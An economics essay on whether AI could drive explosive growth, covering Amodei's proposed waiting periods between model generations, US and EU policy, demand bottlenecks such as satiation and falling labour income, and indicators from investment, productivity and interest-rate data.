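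Smugglers have evaded past embargoes. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and the government eventually gave up. But a spinning machine was much easier to copy than a modern chip factory, which depends on equipment from many specialised suppliers. England was also trying to keep a technology to itself, so its failure shows that such bans are hard to enforce but is weak evidence about whether countries would agree to hold back together.

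### Waiting periods for AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI and then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before AI became dangerously capable. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for a US law but still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

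One of these principles is a waiting period before companies can use a significantly more capable model to build its successor. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The effect of the wait depends on how quickly companies would otherwise produce new models. The table assumes that each model builds the next and that no progress happens during the wait.

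| Time to build each model | Pace with a 14-day wait | Pace with a 60-day wait | Pace with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% of normal | 75% | 67% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The wait therefore matters most if AI starts improving itself very quickly, which Amodei wants to prevent. A 90-day wait would allow at most four rounds of improvement a year. It wouldn't limit how much better each new model could be, and researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the true slowdown would be smaller than in the table. The wait also applies only to AI research, so factories and offices could use the new model straight away, and the economy could still grow explosively with the models it already had.

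The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, considers Anthropic's offer far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei asked for in September.

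Rivalry makes even that hard to sustain. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He says they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Six full waits could use up that lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. Amodei wants tighter controls, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose.

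Another of Amodei's proposals could have a larger effect. As Parekh describes it, government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test models, and could block both a model's release and further training inside the company. Companies would also have to show that safety had kept up with capability before they could pass certain thresholds. This requirement has no fixed end date, so if researchers never learned to make more capable models safe enough, the law could hold AI at its existing level indefinitely. That might or might not cap growth, depending on how much work AI could already do.

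### Where policy is heading

Congress hasn't adopted any of this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled and that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democratic leaders want a bill, and their party takes control of both houses in January 2027, but the White House may resist. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside his company.

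Some politicians want fewer state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft by one Republican and one Democrat in the House would override state AI laws for three years. Amodei wants states to stay free to go further than federal law in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees about the most advanced models.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medical devices. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The duties include human oversight, which could limit growth if regulators demanded a lot of it, but they don't forbid companies to automate the work these systems are used for. The postponement is modest evidence that governments worried about competitiveness will loosen rules on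 using AI before they have much effect.

An agreement between the United States and China could do far more, since together they produce over 40% of world output and their companies make nearly all of the most capable models. In September 2026 they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After another meeting in November, Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Neither step limits what companies may train or automate. For a cap to last, each country would need to be able to check that the other was complying, and both would have to keep accepting the limits as the gains from breaking them grew.

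## Who would buy the output?

Firms expand only if they expect to sell what they make. Moll and Imas say that forecasts of double-digit growth assume, among other things, that someone will buy the output. People often treat four different objections about demand as one.

| Objection | What runs short | Would equal incomes solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| People have had enough of a good | Wants | No |
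| Consuming takes time | Waking hours | No |
| People want some things from other people | Human workers | No |
| Income goes to owners, who save most of it | Purchasing power | Yes |

### When people have had enough

Satiation is the point at which people want little or no more of a good. Farming is the usual example. Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and less than 2% do now, because farms became much more productive and people can eat only so much. Light is a more extreme case. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Diane Coyle cites William Nordhaus's estimate that an hour of good reading light took three hours of work to buy in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second in the late twentieth. Yet electricity generation is only about 2% of UK GDP. Coyle argues that problems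 stop driving growth once they are solved.

This is partly Baumol's cost disease, but satiation would shift spending even if AI improved every industry at the same speed. The economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, whom Imas cites, attribute more than three-quarters of past shifts between sectors to people getting richer and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

People can have enough of every existing good and still want new ones. In a 2026 discussion with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist of the distant past who knows about horses, yurts, yogurt and singers. If told that machines would make everything except the singers plentiful, this economist might predict that people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending.

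Whether new uses will keep up with falling prices is an open question even for computing. Patel notes that the H100, an AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although the world now has much more computing power and better chips. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) asks whether a 1% fall in the price of computing will raise the amount people buy by more or less than 1%. If purchases rise by less than 1%, spending on computing will shrink as computing gets cheaper. He currently thinks it slightly more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected.

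Satiation can also slow growth by making people less willing to invest. Economists use a number, *η*, for how quickly wants fill up. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, the value to them of one more dollar of it falls by about *η*%. If investment earns a return *r* and people discount the future at a rate *ρ*, they choose to let their consumption grow at

$$\text{growth} = \frac{r - \rho}{\eta}$$

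Binder estimated that an automated economy could grow by 80% a year if it reinvested everything. If that is the return on investment and *ρ* is 1%, growth would be 78% a year with *η* at 1, 33% with *η* at 2 and 16% with *η* at 4. It drops below 30% once *η* passes about 2.2. Economists usually put *η* between 1 and 2 at today's incomes, but it could be much higher for people who were a hundred times richer and had nothing new to buy.

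### Only so many hours in a day

The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1965 that consumption takes time as well as money. Someone who goes to a concert, for example, has to buy a ticket and spend an evening there. Staffan Linder, a Swedish economist, argued in 1970 that rising incomes make people feel more rushed, because they have more goods to use in the same number of hours.

The average American consumes about $60,000 worth of goods and services a year, or roughly $10 per waking hour. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply output about 700 times. If population and the share of output that people consume stayed the same, each person would have to spend about $7,000 per waking hour, or $41 million a year.

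Machines could make each hour better. A cure that takes an afternoon is worth more than a treatment that takes a year, and leaves the patient more time for everything else. People also benefit from clean air or a safer house without spending time on them. Better medicine could add waking hours by lengthening lives. But nobody could fit in 700 times as many activities, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from better quality or from goods that take no time.

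The shortage of time would matter little at first, so it is a better reason to expect explosive growth to end than to expect it never to begin. Consumption per person worldwide is only about an eighth of the American level at market exchange rates. Raising the world average to $100 per waking hour would take about 17 years if consumption per person grew 30% a year.

### Things people want from other people

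Starbucks spent several years automating more of its coffee-making, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each café. Imas uses this example to introduce what he calls the "relational sector", in which customers value a good or service partly because a person provides it. For instance, even if AI fully automated a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, patients might still pay extra to hear the result from a person.

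Imas, who is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, tested a related idea with Graelin Mandel by asking people to bid for art prints. People bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-made one. Imas infers that buyers see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce. The experiment is good evidence about art, where rarity has always mattered, but weaker evidence about nursing or teaching.

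Even a mild preference for human work could limit growth, as Trammell explains in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*. Machines can become very numerous, but the number of human workers can't exceed the population. Once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, the value of one more may fall by over half each time their quantity doubles. Suppose it falls by 60%, while the supply of human services stays fixed. After ten doublings, people would have about 1,000 times as many machine-made goods but would spend only a tenth as much on them, relative to human services, as before.

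If people spend a share *h* of their money on human services whose quantity doesn't grow, and output of everything else grows at a rate *g*, total growth is (1 − *h*)*g*. For the total to grow by 30% a year, machine-made output must grow by 37.5% a year if *h* is 20%, and by 150% if *h* is 80%. Better AI can't remove this bottleneck, because buyers of these services want a person to do the work, even if a machine could do it perfectly. Growth would be capped unless tastes changed or new machine-made goods kept *h* from rising.

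Imas and Trammell disagree about whether *h* will rise. Imas points out that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Trammell replies in a comment on the essay that today's rich are choosing among today's goods. He writes that the rich have probably spent more on human services than the poor since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, he adds, but still spend almost nothing on human performers.

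Trammell's history is a strong argument against predicting future spending from what billionaires buy now. But performers are a narrow example. Imas's relational categories, which include care, education and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million Americans. Many of them may have their jobs only because machines can't yet do the work. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much more customers would pay for a person to do the work than for an equally good machine. Imas says the data to do this across the economy don't exist. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the preference for human-made goods, and conclude that none of the nine objections they review decisively rules out explosive growth.

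### Taking the gains as leisure

People may also respond to higher productivity by working less. If output per hour rose by 30% and everyone cut their hours by 23%, the economy would produce about as much as before. Productivity could therefore grow very rapidly while GDP stayed flat, which would be good for the people concerned but wouldn't count as explosive economic growth.

So far, people have taken only a small part of their productivity gains as leisure. Yearly hours per worker in rich countries have roughly halved since 1870, while output per hour has risen more than tenfold. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that his grandchildren's generation would work 15 hours a week, but most full-time employees still work more than twice that.

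Leisure would matter most when AI could do much of the work but still needed people for the rest. Suppose wages rise by 10% a year because the remaining human jobs are essential. A nurse who starts at 25 would earn about four times as much per hour by 40, so she could halve her hours and still earn twice her starting income. If many nurses and electricians did this, the bottleneck would tighten just as their work became more valuable. Under full automation, people could stop working without reducing output. They would slow growth only if they also chose to build fewer machines, a choice the formula with *η* already includes.

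### What if the customers lose their jobs?

People can't buy anything without an income, however many unmet wants they have. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to ten owners. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day and no more. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and everyone can eat more. But once machines take over the groves too, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so output collapses.

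Imas then turns this into a model. Total spending has a baseline part, *κ*, which doesn't depend on current income, and a part that does. If people spend a fraction *m* of each extra dollar of income, and firms produce only what consumers buy, then

$$Y = \frac{\kappa}{1 - m}$$

Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. At first, workers receive 60% of income, so *m* is 0.62. With a baseline of 38, output is 100. AI then makes goods 30% cheaper, but people are close to satiated, so the baseline rises only to 40. The table shows output for different values of the workers' share of income.

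| Workers' share of income | Spending from each extra dollar | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62 cents | 105 |
| 45% | 52 cents | 82 |
| 5% | 24 cents | 52 |

The last row is Imas's example, in which output falls by almost half. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a smaller fall in workers' share, from 60% to 45%. In this "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth rises to 15% a year. Imas's equation gives an 18% fall in output for the same change in workers' share, mainly because it assumes that nobody invests the money that owners save.

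Another estimate supports the idea that owners spend little of their gains. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calculates that an extra dollar of AI profits, as reflected in share prices, adds about 1.6 cents to consumer spending. But people usually spend only a few cents a year from each extra dollar of wealth, so this figure isn't directly comparable with spending from a dollar of wages.

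Individual firms have little reason to protect their customers' incomes. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this problem. Suppose each of ten firms can save $20,000 by replacing a worker, and each replaced worker then spends $40,000 less, with the loss split evenly across the ten firms. Each firm loses only $4,000 of sales from its own decision, so it replaces the worker. When all ten do this, each saves $20,000 but loses $40,000 of sales. In the paper's model, the problem remains even when owners spend part of their extra income. The model shows that firms may automate more than is good for them as a group, but not that total output must fall.

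The most direct remedy is to spread the ownership of capital. In Imas's example, if workers received 58% of the owners' income as dividends, their total share would return to 60% and output would be 105 instead of 52. Alaska already pays residents a yearly dividend from a state fund. Imas proposes giving citizens similar stakes that they can't sell, so that people who lose their wages still own capital. Governments might not act in time, but a sudden rise in unemployment would put them under great pressure, and they sent money to households quickly during the pandemic.

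Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which output falls because people save too little. Young people save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings fund the country's capital. As software lasts longer, demand for programmers rises at first, but old code eventually reduces the need for programmers and wages fall. People then save less, and the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its original level. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

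The island economy fails because owners save too much, so these two stories can't describe the same economy at the same time. Imas concludes that AI probably won't reduce output, because each story depends on several unlikely assumptions, but that weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

### Starving innovation of customers

Growth could also fade because firms foresee weak demand and stop innovating. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) makes this argument in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. Large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment, and the consumer market could then become too small to reward further innovation in AI.

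In the model in BIS's annual report, *Progress and peril* (2026), firms pay to automate another task only if they expect the profits to cover the cost, and some of those profits come from selling to consumers. Automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who invest more of it in AI. Firms see their future market shrinking, so they leave the next task to people even though the technology to automate it is within reach. The model's four scenarios differ in how much AI can automate and how far innovation relies on consumers. The natural interest rate in the table is the rate that keeps the economy at full capacity with stable inflation.

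| Scenario | Growth | Natural interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% | Stays the same |
| Limited productivity gain | Rises by a fixed amount | Rises |
| Explosive growth | Keeps accelerating | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Rises, then falls below its starting level |

*Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth* (Gries and Naudé, 2020) had already presented a model of AI in which a lack of demand could restrict growth. It dropped the usual assumption that one typical household can represent everyone. The BIS model adds firms that look ahead, so an expected shortage of customers can stop automation today.

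However, consumers can buy more every year even as their share of a growing economy falls. If output grows by 30% a year, consumer spending shrinks only if its share of output falls by more than 23% a year. At that rate, the share would drop from the four-fifths of output that Americans consume now to less than 6% after ten years. But a falling share would be enough to discourage innovation, even while spending grew, if the cost of innovating rose in step with total output. BIS says that the outcome depends on things nobody can yet measure well, including how far AI profits rely on consumer demand and how quickly competition reduces those profits. It doesn't say how likely the demand bottleneck is.

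### Can machines be the customers?

Businesses can also provide demand by investing. A robot factory can sell robots to a mine that sells it metal, and GDP counts the new factories and robots as final output, just as it counts restaurant meals. Imas examines this possibility in a second version of his model, where investment starts at 15% of output. After workers' share collapses, investment would have to rise above 50% of output to keep output at 100. He considers this unrealistic without many more profitable projects. If investment stays near 15%, output falls to about 37.

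Yet Binder's planner, who aims to make industry grow as fast as possible, also invests half of output. So an industrial explosion would need about the level of investment that Imas thinks an economy could hardly absorb. Which of them is right depends on the return on that investment. If machines can build more machines within a year or two, investors should have plenty of profitable projects. Patel finds it very hard to imagine a world with human-level AI in which nobody wants to build more data centres.

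In *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) even treats the owners' saving as a cause of growth. As AI shifts income to people who save more, interest rates eventually fall, which makes it cheaper to build more AI. The economy can then move to a state with much more capital, but only if investors keep believing that it will. A loss of confidence can cause a crash that sends it back. Caballero's results are the opposite of Rungcharoenkitkul's, though both start from the same shift of income, because in Caballero's model the return on AI capital doesn't depend on how much consumers buy.

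This reply has a limit, because most people want machines for what they will eventually provide. Suppose an economy spends ten years using nearly all its output to build machines and becomes 14 times as productive. If the owners never want to consume 14 times as much, the last several doublings were a waste, and investors who foresaw this would have stopped earlier. Investment can therefore postpone the need for consumer demand for years, perhaps long enough for explosive growth, but capital that people value only for future consumption must at some point serve consumers.

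Trammell imagines that one robot can become 100 within a year. If each robot is then worth only a hundredth as much relative to consumer goods, the owner is no richer, and the increase in robots may barely show in GDP.

Some buyers have no obvious limit on how much they would buy. Two countries in an arms race each want more weapons than the other, so neither can have enough for long. The United States spent around 40% of its GDP on defence at the height of the Second World War. Governments could also pay for medical research or settlements in space on almost any scale. GDP would count all of this, although explosive growth that came from building weapons might not improve people's lives.

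Some people, and perhaps some future AI systems, may want to accumulate wealth for its own sake. Trammell argues that anyone who never tires of capital will save more than everyone else and will eventually own most of it. If such people began with 1% of all wealth and it grew by 30% a year, while everyone else's grew by 5%, they would own half after about 22 years. In the past, death has interrupted this process. Imas points out that industrial magnates often gave their money away, and others left it to heirs who spent it. Longer lives, or trusts that AI managed according to the founder's wishes, could let the accumulation continue.

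## Are there signs yet that an explosion is beginning?

The start of an explosion would look much like an ordinary technology boom, because both begin with a rush of investment. Growth falls back in an ordinary boom once spending levels off, but in an explosion it would keep rising because the new machines would produce enough to pay for many more.

Five American companies account for most spending on AI data centres. They invested $381 billion in 2025 and expect to invest about $755 billion in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The increase equals 1.2% of US GDP, so it would add about 1.2 percentage points to growth in 2026 if the companies spent it all on American goods. But if spending then stayed at $755 billion, it would add nothing to growth in 2027, and any further boost would have to come from what the data centres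 produce.

### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) looked for early signs that information technology was about to make growth explode. Nordhaus's theory requires the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour (σ) to be above 1. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about his work, describes a simulation with a fixed workforce, a σ of 1.25 and machines that become 10% more productive every year.

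Growth accelerates in this simulation even though the machines never improve faster. With σ above 1, firms use so many more of the cheaper machines that capital's share of income rises. Making capital 10% more productive adds about 3% to output when capital earns 30% of income, but about 8% when it earns 80%. The extra output then pays for more machines.

The acceleration takes a long time to build. The ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, which is 0.2 here. For capital's share to go from 30% to 80%, effective capital per worker must grow about 70,000-fold. That takes 117 years at 10% annual growth, or 80 years at 15%.

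| Sign of an explosion | Why the theory predicts it | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Each worker has ever more effective machines | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines take over work that used to earn wages | Rising, but a century away from the required level |
| Capital goods become cheaper | Better technology lowers the cost of machines | Prices fell slowly, except for computers |
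| Capital grows faster than output | Cheap machines are worth accumulating | It was growing slightly slower |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | The fastest-improving machines must be a large part of the total to raise growth much | Rising, but more than a century away |
| Wages grow faster | Workers stay scarce while machines multiply | Wage growth was slowing |

A seventh test, whether people spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper, also failed. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

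His verdict was reasonable for the data he had, but the dates are less reliable than the signs. He projected past trends at a steady rate, whereas AI could change capital's share much faster by taking over tasks directly. This can happen even if σ between tasks is below 1, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, where automating more tasks raises capital's share while the falling prices of automated tasks lower it.

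### The same series in 2026

Investment in computing has changed most since then. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five companies' spending was 3.3% of US private fixed investment in 2022 and will be about 14% in 2026. These figures overstate AI's share because they include warehouses, offices and spending abroad. The equipment also wears out quickly. If it loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, the companies would own about $2.2 trillion of it at the end of 2027, or roughly 3% of private capital.

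Capital's share of income has risen too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that labour's share of business output outside farming fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But most of the decline came before generative AI, and higher profits from market power could explain part of it.

The evidence on productivity is mixed. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that output per hour has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but that a few industries account for most of the gain and differences in AI adoption explain little of it. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) reports that total factor productivity (TFP) has hardly grown since a surge just after the pandemic. When output per hour rises but TFP doesn't, the usual reason is that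 workers have more equipment, as they would in an investment boom.

Imas reads the figures more optimistically, arguing in the March 2026 update of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to the national data shows signs of gains from AI. The revision is good evidence that productivity grew faster than statisticians had thought, but it doesn't show why.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that AI has sharply raised data-centre investment and memory prices but has had only small effects on productivity and employment so far. There is some evidence that it has affected people early in their careers. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting productivity gains, and think most of the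 change is yet to come.

Another Federal Reserve note, by Soto and colleagues, compares industries by how much of their work AI could affect. If AI were already transforming the economy, productivity in finance or information services should be pulling further ahead of productivity in construction or hospitality. The industries AI could affect more have faster productivity growth, but the trends have changed little over time. Soto and colleagues conclude that the economy is building AI infrastructure but has not yet begun a broad transformation.

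### What interest rates imply

Investors have reasons to look further ahead than the productivity data. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise before growth does. The formula for saving in the discussion of satiation can be rearranged to give the real interest rate:

$$r = \rho + \eta \times \text{growth}$$

With *ρ* at 1% and *η* at 1, the rate is 3% if people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, and 31% if they expect 30%. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds at 2.7%, so investors as a group are not confident that explosive growth is coming soon.

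Investors could still think an explosion fairly possible. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and explosive growth would make this payment almost worthless to people who had become hundreds of times richer. A 10% chance of an explosion would then lower the bond's price by at most 10%, which adds up to 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield. A 50% chance would add up to 2.3 points. Given actual yields, a 50% chance therefore looks too high, but nobody knows *ρ* and *η* well enough to rule out 10%.

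Uncertainty about growth also holds interest rates down, because cautious people save more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI eventually raises expected growth to about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower bond yields slightly.

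### What the investment implies

Wachter and Wachter then ask how productive AI would have to become for the companies' spending to break even. They start with the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022. If this only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, the companies owned $620 billion worth of equipment. Their actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion.

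Suppose productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor *m*, so that the companies want *m* times as much equipment. Over four years they must replace what wears out in the first year, expand the stock, and replace what wears out in the next three years:

$$2{,}452 = 620\,\left[0.25 + (m - 1) + 0.75m\right]$$

This gives an *m* of about 2.7. The AI sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom, so its growth to 2.7 times that size adds about 5% to GDP.

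The larger forecasts depend on more jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and the same chance of one in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Only the top row follows from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, though they also compare the results with industry forecasts. Even a 58% gain spread over seven years adds less than 7 points to yearly growth. If nearly all the gain from two further jumps came in 2029 and 2030, AI would add about 22% a year in those two years.

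The calculation also adds AI output to other output at fixed prices. If σ between the two were 0.5 and AI took over no new kinds of work, a single jump would raise GDP by only 2%, and all three together by 3%. In that case, the companies' revenue would fall as AI became cheaper. Their spending makes sense only if they expect AI to do much more of the economy's work than it does now.

The managers investing in AI could be wrong about future growth. Wachter and Wachter mention the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Each AI company may also be building for customers that its rivals expect to win. Caution could instead make companies invest too little. The spending is good evidence of what managers believe, but much weaker evidence that growth will follow.

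### What 15% growth by 2030 would take

In scenarios from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues instead start with an assumption about how much work AI does by the start of 2030 and calculate the resulting growth. They don't say how likely each scenario is. Their estimates for mid-2026 come mainly from data on the use of Anthropic's Claude models and a Census Bureau survey of firms.

| | Mid-2026 | 5.4% growth in 2030 | 15.4% growth in 2030 |
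|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 14% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses AI | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% to 57% | 57% | 123% |

For AI to do 30% of all work, equivalent to almost half of today's cognitive work, its share would have to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years. In the 5.4% case, its share grows less than ninefold. AI would also do 90% of its share without a person, instead of 75%, and would create no new tasks for people.

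Each input is less than twice as large in the faster case, measuring productivity gains in logarithms as the model does. But the inputs are multiplied together, so the direct effect on productivity is more than four times as large. Investment adds to the difference. GDP ends up 32% higher than it would have been without AI in the faster case and 8% higher in the slower one.

Growth in the model reaches 15.4% without advances in robotics and with almost no help from faster research. The model also doesn't account for a possible shortage of customers. It stops at 2030, so it doesn't show whether growth would stay that high once AI had taken over most of the cognitive work it could do.

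MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares estimates from other economists who use a similar formula with different inputs. Daron Acemoglu assumes AI will profitably take over less than 5% of work, which raises TFP by 0.07% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume about 30%, much as in the 15.4% case, but they get only 0.68% a year because they assume smaller savings and spread the gains over ten years. A similar share of work can therefore produce either modest or very fast growth.

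### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within the next 10 to 15 years needs all of the following to be true:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of turning to things that still need people or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
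5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

If the five were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be only 17%. But they aren't independent. AI good enough to automate most work quickly would probably be good at research too, which raises the chance that both hold. It might also be better at cyberattacks, which lowers it.

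The cyberattack assumption is the only one that adds a new obstacle. An attack that destroyed 5% of a year's output would cut growth sharply that year, but growth would rebound as the economy recovered. Attacks would hold growth down for many years only if the damage kept rising as a share of output.

The research assumption isn't always necessary. Korinek and colleagues have a scenario with 15.4% growth in which research adds less than 1% to the level of output by 2030, and Binder's factories multiply quickly using existing technology. Moll and Imas have a stronger case that fast, economy-wide automation is necessary, since the 15.4% scenario depends on it.

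Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Moll will pay the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill will pay him $10,000. Three other people made bets at the same odds. In total, those betting against fast growth have staked $240,000, and those betting on it have staked $60,000.

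At these odds, a bet against fast growth makes money on average if the probability of fast growth is below 20%. Taking the bet therefore requires less confidence than Moll expressed when he called growth above 10% "extremely unlikely". The odds also don't show exactly what MacAskill believes, because money would be worth less to most people if everyone had become much richer. This may matter less to him because his winnings would go to charity.

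A win for Moll also wouldn't show whether growth had been slow or very fast. He would win even if the economy grew by 12% every year, which would refute his forecast. He would lose in Korinek and colleagues' fastest scenario, where the economy grows at a continuously compounded rate of 15.4%, or almost 17% a year.

### Which indicators could mislead?

Ordinary GDP growth now or in the next year or two is evidence only against an explosion that should have started by then, not against a later one. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027. Jones and Tonetti's slow paths stay close together for 75 years, whether or not machines eventually do everything, and the two adoption equations also give almost identical results at first.

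Reports from people who use AI may be too optimistic. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. Experiments on single tasks may also overstate a firm's gains. If AI makes programmers 10% faster at writing code, their firm may gain almost nothing when testing or approval is the slow step.

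Investment figures can mislead in both directions. Soto and colleagues point out that the largest technology companies increasingly lease data centres, so their own capital spending leaves some of them out. Much of the equipment is imported, and GDP subtracts imports, so a quarter with record spending on computers may show little growth. A later fall in spending could mean that the companies had lost faith in AI, had built enough capacity or couldn't borrow more.

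Even a year of growth above 15% wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun. US output grew by more than that in each year from 1941 to 1943, as factories filled war orders, and fell when the orders stopped.
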